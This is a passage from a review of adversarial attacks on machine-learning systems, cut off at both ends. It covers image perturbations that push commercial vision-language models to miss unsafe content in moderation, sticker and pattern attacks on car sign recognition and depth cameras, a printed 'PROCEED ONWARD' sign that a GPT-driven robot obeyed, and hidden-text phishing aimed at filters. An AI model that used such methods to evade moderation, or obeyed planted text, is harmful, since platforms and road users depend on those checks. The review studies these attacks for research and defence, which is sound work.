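Small tests can also make an attack look more effective than it is. On the 100 image pairs that Jia and colleagues used for tuning, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the six models, about ten points more than on the full 1,000. All of VISTA's main results come from 100 pairs, as do many of the side experiments in the other papers.

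VISTA provides the best test of how much querying the target helps. It covers small squares of the source image with gray, one at a time, and asks a model to describe what is left. Squares that change the description most when covered get more of the perturbation. One version queries an open model, and the other queries the commercial target itself about 121 times per image. At a threshold of 0.3, querying the target raised the success rate from 93% to 97% on GPT-5, from 81% to 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 64% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 images, differences of 4–6 points could be due to chance. In this design, attackers succeed nearly as often without querying the target.

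### Whether people would notice

The papers describe these changes as imperceptible, subtle or visually close to the original. They support this by comparing pixels or showing a few examples, not by asking people whether they can see a difference.

Those measurements suggest the changes are small but not negligible. O-Attack's typical change at 16/255 is about 11 levels on the 0–255 scale. VISTA's is about 8, based on the signal-to-noise figure of 30.2 decibels reported by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. Jia and colleagues measured an average structural similarity of 0.769 across three example images, on a scale where 1 means identical. Noise of this size could well be visible in a plain area such as a clear sky.

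People would probably still recognize the original subject. In the human perception experiments described earlier, people made relatively few errors when naming images with changes of up to 16 levels. Those changes came from different attacks, though, and Nie and colleagues found recognizable outlines of the target picture when they amplified their own perturbations. A person might therefore see faint traces of the target picture but still identify the original subject.

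Whether visible noise matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get an altered picture past a careful editor needs the change to be invisible, while one uploading a forbidden picture for people who want to see it can tolerate some noise.

### Getting past image moderation

Nie and colleagues tested that second situation using UnsafeBench, a collection of images labeled safe or unsafe. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each image contained a particular kind of unsafe content. The four categories were illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content. The table shows how many of the unsafe images the models detected, averaged over the four categories.

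| Model | Unaltered images | Altered with O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

The models often supported their verdicts with innocent descriptions. For example, they described violent pictures as a decorated kitchen or as people walking near a wall.

This is the most practically important result in the four papers because it resembles something people already want to do. It also avoids the dispute over similarity ratings, since the model either flags the picture or doesn't. The attacker's task is easier too, because the model doesn't have to describe the chosen target accurately as long as it mistakes the picture for something harmless.

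Attackers who use this method can also have far fewer attempts blocked. The query attacks on image filters in the previous section had dozens or hundreds of attempts blocked for each image that got through, which could use up many accounts. Here the attacker prepares the image entirely on surrogate models and uploads only the finished version. A platform that relied on GPT-5.5 alone would block only about one upload in eleven.

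However, the test asked general-purpose models a moderation question and did not use a platform's actual moderation system, which might combine several detectors, compare uploads with known images or act on user reports. The models were also mediocre moderators to begin with, missing about a quarter to a third of the unaltered unsafe images.

Attacks that use images to make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse have transferred less reliably. Nie and colleagues cite 2024 work by Schaeffer and colleagues and a 2026 paper as evidence that such attacks often become much weaker on models that were not used to create them.

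### Longer reasoning and simple image filters

In these tests, letting commercial models reason at length before answering made little difference, though it might have helped them notice that a picture didn't make sense. Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of three models on the same 1,000 image pairs. With reasoning, FRA-Attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash.

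Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently help the models resist the attacks. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. They conclude that reasoning can make the error worse, and they show one image that fooled the model only when it reasoned. The six-point difference is weak evidence for this conclusion, because it could be due to chance in a test of about 100 images.

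Yuan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that the attack changes the vision encoder's output and the model reasons from that output. If the output convincingly represents an elephant, the model may reason for longer and still not recover the ostrich. Extra computation might still help if it were used differently, such as to crop or blur the picture and look at it again.

Blurring looks promising as a defense in the only test of it. Yuan and colleagues processed 100 altered images in three ways before showing them to the models. The first row shows FRA-Attack's success rate on 100 unprocessed images.

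| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Light blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |
| Cropping the edges | 59% | 83% | 63% |

JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, made little difference. Cropping the edges seemed to help the attacker, perhaps because the attack optimizes the perturbation on random crops.

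Filtering is less effective against other attacks. Jia and colleagues tried six defenses against IAU-FOA, again with 100 image pairs. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, cut the average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 60.5%. The strongest defense, a neural network trained to clean up altered images, cut it to 58.7%. JPEG compression cut it only to 80.3%.

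In all these tests, the attacker made the images without accounting for the filter. An attacker who expected a blur could include it in the optimization, as IAU-FOA already does with changes of brightness and color, so the 3% on GPT-5.4 may not last. A company would also need to know how much the blur harms the model's reading of ordinary pictures, especially those with small text.

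## Stickers on traffic signs and the cars on sale

An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel, but someone attacking a car can only change objects near the road, which the car's camera sees from changing distances and angles and in varying light. The most famous claim about adversarial examples is that a few stickers can make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### A stop sign classified as "Speed Limit 45"

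Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They designed the stickers to pass for graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing. To find the pattern, they searched for a perturbation δ that minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ + N + the average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t).

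The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The xᵢ are pictures of the sign from different distances and angles, and Tᵢ tilts and resizes the stickers to match each picture. J is the loss against the chosen wrong label t, N penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the weight given to the size of the change. Averaging over the pictures matters most because it favors patterns that work from many viewpoints.

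The network gave the chosen label from all 15 positions tested, 5 to 40 feet from the sign. The researchers also filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the network gave the chosen label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against a second network, similar stickers worked from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Some successes were narrow. From one position, the first network assigned 39% confidence to the speed limit and 30% to the stop sign.

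Eykholt and colleagues built both networks themselves rather than using a car's own software, and they used the networks' parameters to design the stickers. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the network. When they used looser, partly random crops, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%. They described attacks without access to the model as an open question.

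### Distance, angle and finding the sign

In the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a moving camera defeats such attacks. They printed small stop signs altered by standard methods and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 meters, the best attack cut the share of signs that a detector found from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 meters, it cut the share only from 28% to 27%, but the detector was already missing most of the unaltered signs.

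Lu and colleagues also drove toward larger printed signs with a webcam on the windshield. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest, so a car that took a majority vote over the frames would still have recognized it. They wrote that if nobody could make examples that work from most viewpoints, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

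Their attacks had optimized each perturbation for a single view. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) instead optimized the average result over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, much as the sticker method does. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard ImageNet network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as some other wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in two. The network also classified an altered baseball as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. Changing the viewpoint therefore doesn't necessarily defeat an attack, although an attack that must work from a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger perturbation.

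The turtle and the stickers had fooled classifiers, which label pictures that mostly show one thing. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, published by Lu and colleagues in October 2017, tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker study. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

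They suggested that a detector's box around a sign is usually a little off, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. Cropping by hand had avoided this problem. The comparison also put the stickers at a disadvantage, because nobody had designed them to fool those two detectors.

Detectors soon proved vulnerable too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including patterns on physical objects, though the changes had to be large. Eykholt's team had also extended its method to YOLO. These were all research models, and several more years passed before anyone tested such attacks on a range of cars on sale.

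### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They didn't say which car gave which result, but they listed five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits and one recognized both, so there were five functions to attack.

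Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which try to make the car miss a sign. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP₂, the sticker method adapted to detectors, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They first checked the rebuilt attacks on research models, where one did much better than published and the other two did about as well. Mistakes in rebuilding are therefore less likely to explain why the attacks failed on the cars.

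They then made each attack using two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three methods, two surrogates and five functions give 30 combinations. They tested each one three times on the roof of a parking structure by driving toward the sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have.

| Attack | Published rate on research models | Rebuilt attack on research models | Published transfer rate | Successful runs on the cars |
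|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

All six successful runs hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognized both kinds of sign. RP₂ made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5 each worked all three times. The other four versions never hid the stop sign from that car, and no version hid a speed limit sign from it. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer.

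Published transfer rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, and its creators had fooled an unnamed production car with it, but it failed on all four cars here. RP₂ had the lowest rate but worked every time against one car's stop-sign function, which was therefore easier to fool with this attack than the typical research model. Wang and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that the manufacturer might be using an older network design or might have tuned the system to avoid false alarms.

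Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time. But the attacks failed in all 84 runs across the other 28 combinations, which is good evidence that they rarely work on these cars.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts all sales by the five candidate brands, though they tested only one model from each of four brands. The estimate therefore depends on a brand's other models behaving the same way.

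The study also didn't directly test the original claim, which was about misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign rather than hiding it. Wang and colleagues left misclassification for later work.

### How a car's memory affects an attack

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there until they passed its location. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

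With this kind of memory, one correct detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack. Conversely, an appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, needs only one false detection. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign. If hᵢ is the chance of hiding the sign at moment i and aᵢ is the chance of making a false one appear, and the moments are independent, then

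chance of hiding the sign throughout = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₘ

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ).

If the car looks for a sign at ten moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it at all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. To hide it at all ten 90% of the time, the attacker would need to succeed about 99% of the time at each moment. A false sign that fools the car 20% of the time at each moment fools it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

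The number of moments, m, depends on the car's speed. If a sign is visible for d meters, the car travels at v meters per second and storing a sign takes t seconds, then m = d/(v·t). At 30 mph, a sign visible for 30 meters stays in view for about 2.2 seconds. If storing it takes 0.22 seconds, there are ten moments.

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attacks on research models. They printed altered stop signs, measured how often each attack hid the sign at distances up to 30 meters, and calculated what would happen if the model had a memory. They averaged the calculated results over speeds of 25–35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

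| Hiding attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average can mislead. RP₂ hid the sign every time at 25–30 meters but only 10.0% of the time at 5–10 meters, so a car with a memory would nearly always have detected the sign before passing it. Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017, but theirs relied on a majority vote, which requires many good views of the sign rather than one. Two attacks appear to do better in the transfer columns than in the white-box test, possibly because those columns average over six models, some of which are probably easier to fool than others.

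The effect is reversed for false signs. In the white-box test, SIB's hiding attack worked about three times as often as its appearing attack, averaged over distances. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. In transfer, the appearing attack succeeded 64.2% of the time and the hiding attack 12.4%.

These calculations probably exaggerate the effect of memory, because the moments aren't independent. A sticker that fools a network from 20 meters will often fool it from 19. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, a 90% chance of hiding a sign would stay at 90% and a 20% chance of making one appear would stay at 20%. Real cases fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme. On the cars, every combination either worked all three times or never worked, which suggests the outcome depended more on the pattern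 and the car than on chance at each moment.

Memory also can't explain all the failures. One of the four cars showed no evidence of memory, yet all six attacks tried on it failed. The car whose stop-sign function was fooled did have a memory, so the two attacks that fooled it must have hidden the sign at every moment that mattered. Differences between the cars' networks and the surrogates are probably another important cause, as in other transfer attacks.

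Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from different ways of counting success. The original papers generally measured it frame by frame, whereas the car tests counted whole approaches to a sign. After allowing for memory, the average transfer rate on research models is 12.6%, much closer to the result on the cars.

The slow driving may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, starting about 50 meters away, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph, an approach would take less than four seconds, and the car would have far fewer chances to detect and store the sign.

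### False signs shown to cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested appearing attacks on cars, and the results fit the prediction that these attacks are easier. The study used an AI image generator to make pictures that a detector reads as traffic signs but could pass for logos or street art. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

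They made the pictures with YOLO v5 as the surrogate and tested them on two production cars from leading brands, which they did not name. They drove past each picture ten times, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

This is much stronger evidence that products are vulnerable than the 2017 sticker tests, because the attackers had no access to the cars' models. But the results can't be compared directly with those of the hiding tests, because the attack method, the signs and possibly the cars were different. The new method also transferred unusually well between research models. It fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack, which rarely worked on any model except its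 own surrogate.

Whether the pictures count as adversarial depends on what people see in them. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether each image contained a real sign. Only 21% said yes for the pictures the researchers had made, compared with 90% for ordinary signs, so most people weren't fooled. But the pictures weren't especially inconspicuous, since only 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life. They are closer to the fooling images from 2014 because they aren't altered versions of a real sign.

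The researchers also made versions that each lacked one feature of a stop sign. When the word "STOP" was missing, only 19% of people's answers identified the image as a stop sign, but the detector still did so 82% of the time. Removing the shape reduced the detector's rate to 62%, and removing the color reduced it to 69%. The detector relied less on the text than people did, so an attacker could make an object that only the detector identifies as a stop sign.

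Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a false stop sign made a self-driving car stop in all ten runs. They didn't show that either production car would brake when a false symbol appeared on its dashboard.

### Striped patterns and depth cameras

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and the distance is inversely proportional to the shift.

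A repeating pattern makes the matching point ambiguous. Suppose a point 10 meters away shifts by 40 pixels and belongs to a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels. A shift of 50 pixels would match equally well and would put the point at 8 meters, while a shift of 30 pixels would put it at about 13 meters.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this effect to control how far away real obstacles appeared. Their attack requires neither the target's parameters nor a surrogate model, because it exploits how stereo matching works. They tested two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435, along with several research models and standard algorithms. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer.

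The team also tested a real vehicle at a controlled facility, projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle ahead, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Half a second of the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. The cameras are products, but the test vehicle was a research setup, not a car on sale. The lead researcher, Sara Rampazzi, pointed out that the same error can happen naturally, for example with a striped fence. That makes it a safety problem even without an attacker.

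Repetition alone doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a simple repeating patch 7 meters away still appeared to be 7.1 meters away, and then optimized the pattern's spacing. The Florida team's patterns may have worked because they also exploited how the camera samples and aligns its images.

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole vehicle with an optimized texture that made the vehicle blend into the background on the depth map. The researchers tested the effect on driving in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving platform.

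### Robots and simulated drivers

Other recent attacks aim to control where a vehicle goes. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car and displays patterns that steer it toward a destination the attacker chose. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes, all in simulation. It requires the attacker to stay in front of the car and keep changing the pattern, which is much more work than putting stickers on a sign.

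*CHAI* (2025) used a small robotic vehicle that took driving commands from one of OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers put a printed sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" on an obstacle in its path. The model detected the obstacle but still told the vehicle to move forward. The language model was a commercial product, but the vehicle was a research testbed. The attack also differs from the others in this section because the model's mistake was to obey a sign it had read correctly.

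Even when an attack fools a vehicle's vision system, automatic emergency braking or an alert driver may prevent a crash. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) included both in simulated tests of OpenPilot, a widely used driver-assistance system. The tests ran OpenPilot's real control software, which was highly vulnerable to patches targeting its lane centering and cruise control. But the software sometimes braked dangerously late behind another car even without an attack, so a crash in such a test isn't necessarily caused by the patch.

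## What recorded attackers do

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually to find out whether they were possible, so these attacks don't show whether anyone uses adversarial examples to do harm. In 2015, Goodfellow named spammers as people with a reason to use them. Three years later, he co-wrote a paper arguing that most research on defenses had lost touch with attackers like these.

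### What an attacker has to preserve

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined defenses presented as security measures. Well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model gets the changed input wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called these "abstract, toy games" and asked which real attackers face such rules. They sorted attackers by what each must preserve.

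| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Everything a person can see | None found |
| The content of one particular input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| A natural appearance | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| A payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

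Real pirates of boxing matches crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. The altered videos count as adversarial examples here because the content stays the same, but the changes are far larger than any usual perturbation budget allows. Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a product or service where an attacker needed the change to be invisible. A subtle change might go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker whose subtle change fails can switch to an obvious one.

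They also asked whether an attacker would bother with an adversarial example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. They warned that altered signs might not transfer to the models in real cars, and attacks meant to hide signs rarely worked in later tests on production cars. The argument is weaker for attacks that make a car see a false sign. An attacker could put up an ordinary printed sign, but if only the car reads a picture as a sign, it is easier to deny that it was an attack.

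Other popular examples have a similar problem. A driver could alter a license plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph also keeps a human reviewer from reading the plate. A forger could make a cash machine read a larger amount on a check, but a bank teller who looks at the image will see the true amount and reverse the payment. Fooling only the machine is useful when nobody checks its answer, or when the people who see the input are on the attacker's side.

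Even under the standard rules, an attacker may not need to perturb an input. The attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. A model that is 95% accurate has a 64% chance of making at least one error on 20 independent inputs. Many defenses lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they make this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defense for handwritten digits at the time, which limits the damage from changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They let the attacker change background pixels by any amount but kept the digit and the area around it intact. The defended network got every image wrong. Randomly drawn straight lines across the digit also fooled it, after a median of six tries. The defense against small changes therefore did little against large ones that still let people read the digit easily.

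Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point and wrote a separate subsection about it. The others held that a defense should count as less secure if it causes more errors on ordinary inputs. He replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. Random inputs would almost never hit the exact points that the fast gradient sign method finds, but an attacker can select them directly. He therefore still thought transfer made adversarial examples a security concern, though he agreed that researchers had studied the wrong attackers.

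### How common attacks must be before a defense pays

Goodfellow suggests choosing a model according to how often it will face an attacker. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, wrote this trade-off as a formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on unaltered ones. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

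z = A · p.

If A is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 points of accuracy.

This is generous to the robust model, because real ones still fail on many attacked inputs. If R is its robust accuracy, the break-even share of attacks becomes

p = z / (z + R).

The case for a robust model depends on how often attackers turn up and how much harm they do. In the ImageNet averages given earlier, robust models lost about 8.5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and classified about 47% of attacked inputs correctly. At those rates, attacks would have to make up about 15% of inputs for a robust model to break even. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, that share falls to about 2%.

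### A hundred phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in real use. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports that then held over 1,600 entries. The search term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because people who report an incident may describe it in other words.

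Their better evidence came from a security company's phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to check whether a web page imitates a well-known site, for example by copying its logo or login form. When it isn't sure, it passes the page to a human analyst. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 sites that phishers copied most, and was unsure about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then tried to work out what the phishers had done.

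| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo or page | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Stacked or tiled forms and images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

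The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used tricks of that kind for decades. None of the tricks requires a gradient or a copy of the detector.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the phishers had computed gradients, but said that only the phishers could know for certain. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, their slide on whether real attackers compute gradients read "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused some of these pages in a study of how people see them, adds that identifying something as a trick means guessing what the phishers intended. A blurred logo, for example, may just be a bad copy.

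The selection of pages also limits the conclusion, because the study examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, which lie close to its decision boundary. A phisher with a good surrogate would try to push a page well past the boundary, because larger changes transfer better to the real detector. The detector would then classify the page as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would see it. The sample is good evidence that crude tricks are common, but it would miss the most successful gradient attacks.

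### Contestants who could query as much as they liked

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which the attackers did have good access to the detectors. Contestants had to rewrite ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. They could send as many pages as they wanted and saw each detector's score. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven.

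| Final rank | Queries | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, who finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The winners had planned to train copies of the detectors, as in a surrogate attack. When they saw how few queries the leading team had used, they relied on their knowledge of HTML instead. Their win shows that experts can do without a surrogate, but the ranking favored teams that used few queries, which made copying the detectors unattractive. An attacker who has no reason to limit queries might prefer the fourth team's approach, which probably took little human effort.

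Most real systems are harder to attack. Facebook told the researchers that it checks for spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behavior. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the kind of image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears typically can't tell which layer caught it, and so learns less from a blocked post than from the single yes or no that Lipton imagined.

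Academic research has mostly studied different targets from those of recorded attackers. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% ran tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system.

### The access that practitioners report

Lipton's premise was that attackers often lack access to the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tested this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) by asking 271 people who work with AI what an outsider could do with one of their systems. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders had the model and could submit inputs, which is enough for a white-box attack. In 34.6% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs, with or without the model. A quarter of participants said outsiders had no access to the data, the model, its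 inputs or its outputs.

The survey therefore supports Lipton's view that white-box access is rare. It also supports Goodfellow's view that attackers have other options, at least for about a third of systems.

Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that outsiders could send with the smallest number that 11 published query attacks needed.

| Queries | Systems that allow outsiders this many | Published attacks that need this many |
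|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Under 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100–1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000–100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

They concluded that research often assumes too much in attackers' favor, because few systems set their query limit at the number most attacks need. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Adding up the rows shows that at least 24% of the systems allow more than 1,000 queries, so nearly all of the published attacks could run on them.

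The survey also covered attacks that tamper with training data, copy a model or extract private information. Each was possible on some participants' systems, so Grosse and colleagues didn't dismiss research on any of them. Nearly half of the participants fine-tuned models made by someone else. If the original model is public, an attacker could download it and use it as a close surrogate for the target, so keeping the fine-tuned model secret may protect it less than its owner thinks.

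Participants described their own systems and may not know every way an outsider could gain access. Their answers also cover what outsiders could do, not whether anyone had a reason to do it.

### Incidents in which someone evaded a real product

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases. Most came from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization. Only one of the eight describes criminals who made money. The others include academic demonstrations, a leak of a face-recognition company's data, and Google's accusation that Microsoft had copied its search results.

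In one profitable case, criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. They stole photographs of other people and animated them with deepfakes so that the system would accept them as live people. They obtained $77 million. The attack was impersonation rather than an adversarial example, because the criminals wanted the system to recognize someone else's face, and a person watching the video might have recognized the same face.

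The best example of evasion came from security researchers who tested the antivirus product Cylance, which combined a machine learning detector with a list of trusted software to avoid false alarms. The researchers worked out the list from the product, then inserted text associated with trusted programs into malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. They needed only a copy of the product, which the company sold to home users, and did not need gradients. Raff and colleagues recognized this as the attack that Lowd and Meek had used on spam filters in 2005. It is one of the few cases where they thought a more robust model was among the only workable remedies.

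They also included the 2019 attack on Proofpoint's email filter and classified it as a transfer attack, but didn't say whether the researchers computed gradients on their copy of the product's model. Like the Cylance attack, it ended with a report to the company and no known victims.

Criminals are scarce in this review partly because of how Raff and colleagues chose their cases. They left out ATLAS entries that relied only on human effort, but the phishing pages suggest that many criminals work this way. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse et al. collected 32 incidents from earlier reports and new ones, and found that many resulted from lapses in ordinary security and privacy practice. The published reports often lacked the details needed to work out what the attackers wanted.

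### A million emails with hidden text

In the largest recorded use of altered inputs in these sources, phishing emails offered expiring rewards or gift cards and also contained long passages of harmless text that the recipient couldn't see. The hidden text included stories and project notes full of words like "puppy", "training" and "book". Barracuda, an email security company, counted more than a million such emails between April and July 2026 (*Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million*, 2026).

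The trick works because a filter may read an email's source code, while a person sees only the displayed message. If five words in a 20-word message are suspicious, adding 400 harmless hidden words reduces their share from 25% to 1.2%. The senders used formatting commands to shrink the hidden text to nothing or move it thousands of pixels off the screen. They combined several commands in case a filter recognized one. They also put invisible characters inside "password" so that a filter looking for the exact word wouldn't find it.

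These emails are clear adversarial examples, since the message to the recipient stayed the same. The method is Lowd and Meek's good-word attack with the extra words hidden, and it requires no queries, surrogate or gradients. Barracuda says the same method can work against filters built on large language models, unless their makers have trained them to ignore text the recipient can't see.

Barracuda's figure counts emails that used the trick, all of which the company detected, so it doesn't measure how many got through. Barracuda also sells the kind of protection it recommends. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, has a machine-written summary that goes further, stating that AI defenses failed to detect the threats effectively. An incident database can therefore overstate this kind of attack as well as miss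 it.

Other companies have seen the same trick. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* draws on more than a year of observations from March 2024 onward, and reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate email. A filter can therefore treat the hidden text itself as a warning sign.

The table compares the cases in which someone tried to get an input past a real system.

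| Case | Who did it | What access they had | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
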